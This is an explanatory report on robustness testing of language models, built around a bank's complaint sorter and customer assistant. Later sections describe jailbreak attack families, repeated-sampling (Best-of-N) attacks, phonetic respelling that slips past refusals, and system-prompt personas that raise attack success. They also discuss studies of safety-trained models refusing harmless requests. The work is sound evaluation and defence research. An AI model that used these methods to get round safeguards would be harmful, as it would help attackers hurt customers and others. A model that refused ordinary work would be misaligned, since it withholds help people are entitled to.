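Rewriting adds a model call to every message, which costs money and delays the answer. It can also introduce errors that are hard to spot. If the rewriter turns "a shop I have never visited" into "a shop I visited", the sorter may file the message under card payments, which is correct for the new text, and the bank will miss the fraud. A bank that uses a rewriter should keep the customer's original message for the staff who handle the complaint.

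### Reasoning step by step

Written reasoning can raise accuracy on misspelt text without making a model much more robust. On clean mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 42% when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned first. When letters in the problems were swapped, it scored 40% and 70%. Reasoning increased the accuracy drop from 2 points to 20, but it also helped the model solve 30 more of every 100 misspelt problems. A bank with these results should turn reasoning on, even though comparing only the drops would favour leaving it off.

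In Brittlebench, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from altered inputs by less than half a point. It improved accuracy only slightly on two of the six benchmarks, MathQA and TruthfulQA. Using GPT-5 to judge the reasoning, Romanou and colleagues found that altered questions led to worse reasoning, which was associated with lower accuracy.

When the model writes out its reasoning, it generates more text for every message, so the service becomes slower and more expensive. The bank's program must also pick out the final category from a longer reply. If the reasoning mentions both fraud and card payments, a poorly written program may pick the wrong category.

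### Voting over several phrasings

The bank could have the model sort three phrasings of each message and take the majority answer. If the model is right 88% of the time on each phrasing and its errors are independent, at least two answers will be right 96% of the time. But if the same 12% of messages fail in every phrasing, the vote will still be right only 88% of the time.

None of these studies measured such a vote. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who ran OLMo-2 7B on the same prompt split into tokens in several ways. This solved some problems that ordinary repeated sampling missed, but could hurt performance on easy ones. They counted a problem as solved if any run was correct, which requires knowing the right answer, whereas in a vote two wrong runs would outvote one correct run.

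Sorting a message in three phrasings takes three calls, plus the work of writing the alternatives. If one model writes all the alternatives, it may leave the same detail out of each. Split votes could still be useful, because the bank can send those messages to its staff.

### Fixed fields in the form

Some information can't be recovered once a customer has mistyped it, so it makes sense to check it on entry. The bank's form could ask the customer to pick the disputed payment from a list and answer "Did you make this payment?" with yes or no. The software would then have the right amount and date, and a mistyped "never" would matter much less.

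None of these experiments tested such a form, so its benefit is unknown, and it won't help with scanned letters. It shifts some of the sorting to customers, who may pick the wrong payment or misunderstand the question. Someone whose problem doesn't fit the options may choose a false answer just to continue. The bank should therefore keep a free-text box and try the form with real customers, counting how many give up as well as how many messages reach the right team.

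### Fine-tuning on noisy text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Suresh and colleagues used it to improve how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about speech transcripts, which contained misheard and wrongly split words. They trained small additions to the model on 5,000 pairs of noisy and clean passages, so that the internal features for a noisy passage moved closer to the average for clean ones. They then tested it on 5,351 other questions and counted answers that exactly matched the expected text:

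| Passages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | 49.45% | 58.33% |
| Clean text | 59.97% | 67.88% |

This is the largest consistent gain among the repairs, but little of it is a gain in robustness. Accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, so the gap between clean and noisy passages narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. The model may mainly have become better at question answering. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned only on clean passages would help show how much the noisy examples contributed.

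Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned their toy GPT-2 model on misspelt stories. They left the typos out of the training target so the model would learn to read typos without learning to write them. The final error measure was more than 3% lower when they trained on the stories that most disturbed the model's internal features than when they trained on those that disturbed them least. The bank could apply the same idea more simply by training on real messages that its software gets wrong.

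Fine-tuning needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights or a supplier's training service, and the bank has to repeat the fine-tuning when it changes models. The model may also learn to handle only the typos that one generator produces. Kumar and Mishra note that whether a repair works often depends on the specific weakness it targets, which makes the results hard to generalise. The bank should test a fine-tuned model on kinds of error that it left out of training, and on clean messages, where the model may have got worse.

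### Retesting after a change

A developer who has studied the failed messages may add "visted" to the corrector's dictionary or include one of the messages in the instruction as a worked example. The software will then do better on those messages, even if it handles other typos no better. To check whether the repair helps with other typos, the tester needs new changed inputs, made with new random seeds from original messages the developer hasn't seen. The tester can use the paired comparison again, with the old and new versions of the software sorting the same messages.

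Old failures are worth keeping because a later change can bring a fixed fault back. The tester can't use them to estimate the overall failure rate, since they were selected for having failed. They can also make a useless repair look successful, because results vary between runs and some stored failures will pass next time even if nobody has changed anything. Suppose the bank has kept 120 failures and the repaired software passes 40 of them. If the old software now passes 20 as well, the repair accounts for only about 20 of the 40. Each stored case should include the exact message, the correct category, the instruction and the model version, so that the tester can reproduce the original conditions.

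The bank should run both sets again whenever it changes the model, the instruction, the list of categories, the spelling corrector or the settings. A new model may have a different tokeniser that splits different words, so failures stored from the old model may not cover the new one's weak points. Sensitivity can also change between versions of one model. Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2 7B through its development and found that failures on alternative token splits fell sharply when its developers began training it to follow instructions.

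Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The bank should request a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and otherwise run a smaller test every month. If accuracy falls although the bank has changed nothing, the tester can rerun the stored messages and compare the new replies with the old ones.

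## How a jailbreak test is run and where it differs

The bank's sorter can do little harm, because the surrounding program accepts nothing but a category name. Suppose the bank now adds an assistant that writes replies to customers. It could write the fake login page that an attacker wants, so the bank needs a jailbreak test as well as its typo test. Each stage has a counterpart in the test plan that the bank already uses:

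| Jailbreak test | Natural-robustness test |
|---|---|
| State the threat model | Find out how customers write |
| Choose harmful requests | Draw ordinary messages and agree on their categories |
| Choose attack families and a budget of attempts | Choose kinds of change, their rates and the number of versions |
| Run attempts, which may adapt to the replies | Make the changed messages, usually at random |
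| Judge whether each reply is harmful and useful | Compare each answer with the correct category |
| Report attack success rate by budget | Report the accuracy drop and flip rate |

### Fixed disguises and adaptive attempts

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested the Anthropic models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco assumed an outside attacker who can send text and read the replies but can't see the model's weights or probabilities. The tests left out the filters and monitoring that a company might add, so the results describe the models and not a finished application.

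The test used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attacks. Two don't use the model's replies. Static obfuscation disguises each request in fixed ways, six in this study, and persuasion rewrites it once to make it seem more acceptable. The other two adapt the request to the model's replies. In iterative rewriting, a second language model revises the request based on the refusal, for up to 12 rounds. In tree search, the second model tries several rewrites at once and continues only with the promising ones, here for up to three levels.

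Static obfuscation resembles the bank's rule-made typos, because a program sets every change before the model answers. Tree search is closer to AORTA's beam search, but it uses a score for harmfulness instead of the model's confidence in a category.

| Attack family | Attempts per request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 6 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
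| Persuasion | 1 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative rewriting (part of the list) | 1 | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 1 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

These attack success rates are successful attempts divided by total attempts, but what counts as one attempt varies by row. A whole tree search counts as one attempt, although it sends many messages, while each of the six disguises counts separately. The 80 successes of static obfuscation against Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 8.52% for tree search. By either measure, fixed disguises almost never worked against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, and adaptive attempts worked much more often.

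The results for Fable 5.1 are harder to compare with the others because Franco tested it later and with a newer attacker model. A stronger attacker could explain part of the rise since Fable 5, and Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 differ by only 18 successes out of 7,826, which could easily be chance.

Empty replies complicate the comparison too. Across persuasion and tree search, Fable 5 returned nothing in 43.9% of attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among tree searches that drew a reply, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to answer. But the two models answered different sets of attempts, so the figures don't show that they are equally safe once they reply.

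The choice of requests also affects the average. The bank can weight its test messages by how often customers send each kind, but nobody has a comparable record of what attackers ask for. The 55 subcategories in Franco's list have 28 to 599 requests each, and their results vary widely. On phishing and ransomware, the subcategory closest to the fake login page, persuasion and tree search together succeeded in 26.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and almost never against the Fable models. On psychological manipulation, they succeeded in 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1. The bank should therefore look at the results for the kinds of harm its assistant could plausibly contribute to, as well as the overall rate.

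### Success rate and budget

Attackers can try again, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries. If tries are independent, a 1% chance of success per try becomes 63% over 100 tries. But if 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however many times each request is repeated. Both cases have the same success rate on a single try, so the tester has to measure success over different numbers of tries, such as one, ten and 100.

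In Franco's tree searches, about half of the successes against Fable 5 (247 of 477) came at the first of the three levels. The paper elsewhere reports 393 confirmed successes, so this share is approximate. The split between levels suggests that a small search would have found much of what the full search found.

Sending the same prompt again can also change the result. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each attack prompt, and a judge scored each from 0 to 1 for harmful help. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got at least one 0 and at least one 1. A tester who collected only one reply would have misjudged many of these prompts. The bank treats variation between identical runs as a baseline for its typo results, whereas an attacker can exploit it by asking again.

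Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAS* that attack success rate also depends on the prompts, the settings for generating replies and the judge. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know all three, as well as the budget.

### A judge instead of a label

The tester knows that the stolen-card message belongs under fraud and can check the sorter's answer automatically. The right response to a harmful request is also known, but replies are harder to check because both refusals and harmful help can take many forms. A reply may agree cheerfully and then offer nothing an attacker could use, or it may appear to refuse and then help. When Franco read a sample of confirmed successful attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of these went on to give the requested content.

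The judge therefore has to decide whether the reply complies and whether it would help someone do harm. The second is harder to judge, because instructions can look convincing and still fail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier studies in which many apparent jailbreaks contained invented or useless instructions, and one in which models' answers misled judges by sounding harmful when they were not.

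Testers usually have a language model judge the replies, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. In Franco's test, a fast scorer flagged possible successes during the attack, and then a panel of five models from different companies judged each flagged reply. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five classified the reply as harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged replies, depending on the attack and the target. Because it reviewed only flagged replies, it couldn't correct the scorer's misses.

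The rule for the panel makes a large difference. For persuasion and tree search together, the success rates under different rules are:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

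Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks between the second row and the third. The sharp fall in the last row is mostly due to one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges rated 58% to 67% harmful. Comparing the panel with people's ratings of full replies would show which judge is most accurate, but Franco has done this only on small samples.

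### Why judges did little better than a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares the verdicts of four widely used older judges with a large set of human ratings. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected 6,642 human ratings of the replies. The main comparison included equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).

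This doesn't mean that judges misread half of all replies. The researchers asked people to rate only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, had therefore mostly dropped out. The result is still serious, because the flagged replies are the ones that make up an attack success rate. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, apparently because it swapped the two percentages.)

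A judge can label most replies correctly and still report a success rate that is far too high. Suppose it correctly labels 950 of 1,000 replies as refusals and flags the other 50 as harmful. If only 11 of those 50 are harmful, the judge has labelled 961 replies correctly, an accuracy of 96.1%, but it reports a success rate of 5.0% when the true rate is 1.1%.

More tries give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. One attack in the study tries each request up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 replies, even if none of them is harmful. In one of the study's comparisons, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

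The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. A reported 8% with a precision of 22% becomes about 1.8%. Precision varies with the attack and the model, so the bank can't use a figure from a published study. People would need to read a random sample of the replies flagged in the bank's own test. They should also read some of the unflagged ones, because the correction doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed.

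The human raters scored how far the model went along with the request, not whether the reply was useful, so a program that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The rate of replies that would help someone do harm may therefore be lower than the corrected figures.

More judges don't necessarily solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement among four out of five judges doesn't prove that they are right. The four included Llama Guard 3 and a classifier built on Llama 2, which are far weaker than the models on Franco's panel, so the coin-flip result may not apply to that panel.

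### Seven models, two rankings

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much a ranking can depend on the judge. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models, 50 from each of five attack families, and collected one reply per prompt. One judge, a phrase list like IBM's, counted a reply as a success if it had at least 50 characters and none of the listed refusal phrases. The other, Phi-4, labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models tested, so it judged its own replies.

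| Model | Phrase list | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest model to jailbreak when the phrase list was the judge, but among the hardest when Phi-4 was. Much of the difference arose because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. These missed refusals account for at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1 8B. Without those 49, the attack success rate against it falls from 40.8% to 21.2%. The phrase list failed on a harmless formatting change, which is the kind of fault that natural-robustness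 testing looks for.

Phi-4 is not a reliable reference either. It was given only the first 500 characters of each reply, so it could have missed replies that began with a refusal and gave harmful help later. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful replies as successes after they had seen its results. They haven't yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The last column uses a stricter standard, but every rate in it except Mistral 7B's represents between one and seven replies, too few to rank the models.

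Counting partly harmful replies, obfuscation was the most successful attack family in this study. It drew harmful or partly harmful replies to 62.3% of prompts, though Phi-4 rated only 7.1% as fully harmful. Broadly similar disguises had almost no success against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The models, prompts and judges all differ between the two studies, so the gap has no single explanation. Still, a bank that runs a small open model shouldn't assume the model resists obfuscation as well as Anthropic's models do.

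### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, just as a sorter that always answers "other" passes every consistency test. Such a model would be useless to a customer who writes, "I typed my password into a fake login page. What can the thief do with it?" This customer needs help quickly, but the message shares several words with an attacker's request.

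Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest about 75%. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sounded alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, also rose above 20%.

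Lu and colleagues found that the models treated the two kinds of prompt as very similar during training, so learning to refuse one also raised the probability of refusing the other. They propose an extra training stage that first teaches the model to tell the two apart. Commercial models are much larger and had more elaborate safety training, so the 20% figure isn't an estimate for them.

Safeguards added around a model can have the same side effect. Niloy and Rahaman added an instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them. On 20 attack prompts, the success rate fell from 50% to 10% for Mistral 7B and from 45% to 5% for Llama 3.1 8B, as measured by the faulty phrase list. They didn't check how many harmless requests the models then refused. They did test three other safeguards on ten harmless prompts, and none were blocked. With such a small sample, the true rate of wrongful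 blocking could be as high as about 26%.

For a better check, the bank can take ordinary fraud complaints it already has, send them to the assistant before and after adding a safeguard, and count the refusals. It should report this count next to the attack success rate, because either figure is easy to improve by making the other worse.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats errors and attacks separately (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A customer's typos fit this description. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It lists adversarial examples among these attacks but doesn't name jailbreaks.

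Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones, and they place jailbreaks closer to paragraph 5. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, support this reading. Recital 75 deals with errors and unexpected situations and recital 76 with malicious third parties, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out. However, it isn't obvious that the Act's phrase "unauthorised third party" covers a person who jailbreaks the bank's assistant, since that person may be a customer with every right to use it.

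Legal writers use "robustness" in different ways. Nolte and colleagues connect the Act's use of the word with ordinary errors and shifts in the data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), discussing Article 15, uses it to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards. If a supplier tells the bank that its model meets the Act's robustness requirement, the bank should ask which paragraph of Article 15 the supplier tested against, and how.

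Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so it probably doesn't cover the bank's complaint sorter. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate or attack success rate, and paragraph 2 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

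## What ordinary-noise results say about resistance to jailbreaks

There is little evidence that models which do well on typo tests also tend to resist jailbreaks, or vice versa, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Still, there are plausible reasons to expect a link, and both buyers and suppliers may assume one. A bank may hope to learn about jailbreak resistance from a typo test, and a supplier may advertise its model as robust in general because it has a low attack success rate.

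### The case for a shared weakness

Ordinary-noise tests and jailbreak tests can both expose a model that reacts to how a text looks instead of what it means. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* traces several kinds of attack to one cause, the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input tokens. On this view, a model that misfiles a complaint because of the typo "visted" may also fail to recognise a harmful request when somebody respells it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly suggests that refusals may be fragile and superficial, since simple tricks can get past them.

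Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, describe a way to disguise harmful requests that fits this account. They mixed languages and respelt words by sound, as people do in text messages. Words that would normally prompt a refusal were then split into harmless-looking tokens. The models still understood the requests, but their safeguards failed.

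Ordinary typos and the deliberate misspellings used in jailbreaks both break words into unfamiliar tokens, so typo tests and jailbreak tests may well probe the same mechanism. A model can still do well on one and badly on the other. If it understands misspelt requests, it would probably pass a typo test, but the same skill lets attackers disguise harmful requests with misspellings. A model that can't understand a garbled request for a fake login page can't write the page. Better reading of misspelt text could therefore make a model easier to attack, unless its developer also trains it to refuse harmful requests that are misspelt.

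### What refusals react to

Refusals can depend on harmless parts of a request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents. A model that learns to refuse it may also come to associate filing cabinets and office documents with refusal. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from such training examples and had GPT-4o reword the harmless remainder in three steps, each further from the original. They then measured how often two models refused these harmless requests after safety training that mixed harmful and ordinary examples:

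| Harmless request | Llama 3 variant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| Reworded, details kept | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Some details dropped | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Most details dropped | 45.4% | 31.7% |

The Llama 3 variant was an "uncensored" version that refused less than 4% of these requests before the training.

The models refused requests because of their subject, regardless of their purpose. Exact wording had little effect, since simple rewording changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. The models would score well on a test that only compares outputs before and after rewording, because they refused harmless requests so consistently.

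Xue and colleagues also found that a model can resist harmful requests yet fail at ordinary tasks. They trained the Llama 3 variant to refuse harmful requests and added about 22,000 general examples to preserve its other abilities. Harmful requests then succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on each of three benchmarks, but the model also refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the general examples with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the model refused only 1.0% of the mathematics problems, but harmful requests succeeded more often, at 2.1% to 8.0%.

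*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar remedy, which trains the model on pairs of prompts about the same event or institution. Each pair contains a request for a factual explanation and a request for advocacy or persuasion. This training sharply reduced refusals of the harmless prompts, while refusals of harmful ones stayed high.

### Why a good typo result may not carry over

A model learns to read misspelt complaints mainly from its general training text, which contains many typos. It learns to refuse harmful requests in a separate, later stage, and the effort a company puts into that stage has little to do with how well the model reads.

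Some attacks don't alter the wording of the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* lists three: fine-tuning the model on a few examples, writing a harmful opening for its answer, and changing how it picks tokens. A test that alters the user's spelling can't measure resistance to any of these.

The attacker also chooses the input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* offers a formal link between the two properties, which applies to attacks that make only small changes:

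V ≤ 1 − R

Here V is the model's vulnerability to such attacks, and R is the expected probability that it keeps its decision when the input changes slightly. If R is 0.99, the attacks succeed at most 1% of the time. When an attacker can choose any small change, this bound can hold only if R accounts for the most damaging one. The bank can't use the average from its typo test as R, because an attacker can search for a version that fails even when random ones rarely do. The bound also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the whole request.

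### One success in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a random rewording of a harmful request gets harmful help once in 1,000 attempts. If 1,000 users each ask once, the bank can expect about one failure. If one person makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, about one of 1,000 users would succeed with a single attempt each, and about 632 would succeed with 1,000 attempts each. Repeated random variation has been used as an attack since at least 2024, under the name Best-of-N.

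The 63% assumes that every request is equally hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) drops this assumption. It gives each request its own chance of success per attempt and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance on one attempt is α/(α + β). The average chance of at least one success in N attempts is

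1 − Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the share of requests that still resist shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, so extra attempts help less. The table applies the formula to invented cases with the same average chance on the first attempt, and adds the two extremes:

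| How requests differ | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Moderately (α = 1, β = 999) | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| Widely (α = 0.1, β = 99.9) | 0.1% | 6.7% | 21% | 37% |
| One in 1,000 always works, the rest never do | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even at 100 attempts per request, the top two rows have similar results, but at 1,000 their results are quite different. The bottom two rows have low averages, but a few of their requests are much easier than the rest.

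Attempts can also depend on one another. If an attacker sends ten versions 100 times each, and the model always gives the same reply to the same text, the 1,000 attempts count as only ten, and the chance of success is about 1%. An attacker who learns from refusals can do better than the formula predicts. If he fails 100 times and then finds an approach that works once in 200 tries, he has about a 99% chance of succeeding within the remaining 900.

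The bank can partly control the number of attempts. If it locks an account after 20 refused requests, an attacker whose attempts succeed at the original rate of one in 1,000 has about a 2% chance of success per account. The bank's typo test assumes that customers write once and wait for an answer, so there is no reason for it to measure the effect of such a limit.

### Typos in harmful requests

To find out whether typos affect refusals, a tester has to put typos into harmful requests. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) did this with several open models, using realistic changes that included typos and paraphrases. The changes made some responses less safe and others safer, in some cases turning an unsafe response into a safe refusal.

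As in the bank's typo test, changes in both directions can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model gives harmful help for ten of 100 harmful requests. When the requests contain typos, it refuses five of those ten but helps with five of the other 90. The success rate is 10% both times, but an attacker who tries both versions of each request gets harmful help with 15.

As a safeguard, some developers use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags malicious intent. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors can disturb such probes while the model usually responds as before. The paper describes its heaviest typo test, which puts a neighbouring-key error in every second word, as a stress test, not a model of typical users.

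Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes the same problem in probes for Llama 3.1 8B. In cross-validation, its probe ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. That score doesn't show how the probe handles misspelt text. Zenity Labs says developers can fix the problem by building the probe differently. If the bank uses a probe, it should run its typo test on the probe's decisions as well as the assistant's replies, using both harmless and harmful messages.

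### A new instruction, the same attack

An ordinary change to the input outside the attack prompt can alter an attack's success. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the system prompt, the instruction an application sends before the user's text. They used seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, three published attacks and 50 harmful requests. Each model ran with the default setting and with five system prompts that gave it a personality, such as conscientious or agreeable. They created each attack prompt once, under the default setting, and reused it unchanged.

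Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded against any model in any setting. With one of the attacks, the default success rates for the same seven models ranged from 2% to 98%. A tester who checked only whether the models still refused plain harmful requests under a new system prompt would have given all seven a perfect score.

The table gives the results of this attack for four of the models. The stability score is one minus twice the standard deviation of the six success rates, so a score of 1 means the setting made no difference.

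| Model | Default setting | Five personalities | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% to 58% | 0.600 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% to 84% | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% to 86% | 0.621 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% to 98% | 0.977 |

The first attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, but on 29 of 50 when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality, which is far too large a change to be chance. The same personality raised the success rate by only four percentage points under the second attack and not at all under the third, so the personality isn't unsafe in itself. Vicuna has the highest stability score of the seven models because the attack nearly always works on it.

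Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack's success rate above the default. This count is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a similar one. If the six settings differed only by chance, the default would have the highest success rate in about one combination out of six, and some personality would exceed it in the other 17 or 18. The size of the largest changes is much more convincing evidence than this count.

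Everyday roles had large effects too. In a test of 15 role prompts that users had shared online, the default success rate was 14%. It rose to 64% when the system prompt told the model to act as a philosophy tutor and fell to 4% for a performance engineer.

Even the wording of a personality prompt affected the success rate. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each prompt and tested them on Llama 2 13B. They emphasise that the five personalities kept the same order of risk. But for every personality, the paraphrases had a higher average success rate than the original, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The original "agreeable" prompt looked safer than the default, with a success rate of 6% compared with 14%, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4%.

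These models are all old, so the rates don't carry over to current ones. The attacker in this experiment also never adapted to the new system prompt, so a lower success rate may only mean that the old attack didn't suit that prompt. An attack written for the bank's own assistant might succeed more often. The bank should therefore run its jailbreak test with its own instruction in place, and repeat it whenever someone rewords that instruction.

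### Sixteen models with both scores

The most direct way to look for a link is to score the same models on both tests. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, provide the figures for 16 models, although they don't calculate the correlation between them. Their robustness score is the share of answers that stayed the same after changes such as spelling mistakes, emojis, hashtags and irrelevant text. Their jailbreak score is the share of attack prompts that the model refused, averaged over 15 kinds of attack. Six of the models show how the two can diverge:

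| Model | Answers unchanged | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.8% | 82.7% |
| Yi-Lightning | 97.1% | 65.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88.8% | 59.8% |

The larger Llama model gave steadier answers to noisy input than the smaller one but refused fewer jailbreaks. The two Claude models refused jailbreaks almost equally often, though one changed its answers far more than the other when the input was noisy.

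Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so a very close link is unlikely, but there could be a moderate one or none. For the ten models that also have a robustness score on open-ended questions, that score's correlation with jailbreak refusals is about −0.2, which is just as uncertain.

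The rankings also depend on small differences. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 312 questions. If that is the total, the three models that tied for the best robustness score each changed two answers, and GPT-4o, in fourth place, changed three. Several models come from the same company and probably share training methods, so the 16 models provide less evidence than 16 unrelated ones would. All 16 models tested are now old. A better study would include current models from more developers and repeat both tests to show how much the rankings vary by chance.

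One of the 15 attacks in the study by Huang and colleagues adds deliberate typos to harmful requests. Even for this attack, the correlation between resistance and the robustness score is only 0.27. On average, the models refused 87% of the misspelt requests and 43% of those that used an invented scenario. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 90% and 20%, so a jailbreak test that consisted only of typos would have made it look much safer than it was.

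### Voting over altered copies

One kind of defence against attacks depends directly on the model's robustness to ordinary changes. The software makes several randomly altered copies of each message, sends them to the model, and refuses if the model refuses most of them. This can stop an attack that relies on an exact string of characters, because random edits break the string.

Suppose an attack works on 30% of altered copies of a prompt, independently of one another. With a majority vote over five copies, it succeeds only 16% of the time. But an attack that relies on a persuasive story may survive small edits and work on 90% of the copies. It then succeeds 99% of the time, so voting makes the model slightly easier to attack with this kind of attack.

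The defence is useful only if the software still handles ordinary requests correctly after the same edits. In the bank's typo test, accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. If the same messages failed in every altered copy, voting wouldn't correct the errors, and the defence would lower accuracy on clean messages by four percentage points. Heavier edits would break more attacks but could lower accuracy further.

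Edits cause a further problem for an assistant that writes replies, because they may change an amount or a name. The software could use the edited copies only to vote on whether to refuse, and answer the original message if the vote allows it. That protects the customer's details, but if the vote wrongly allows an attack, the model receives the original version.

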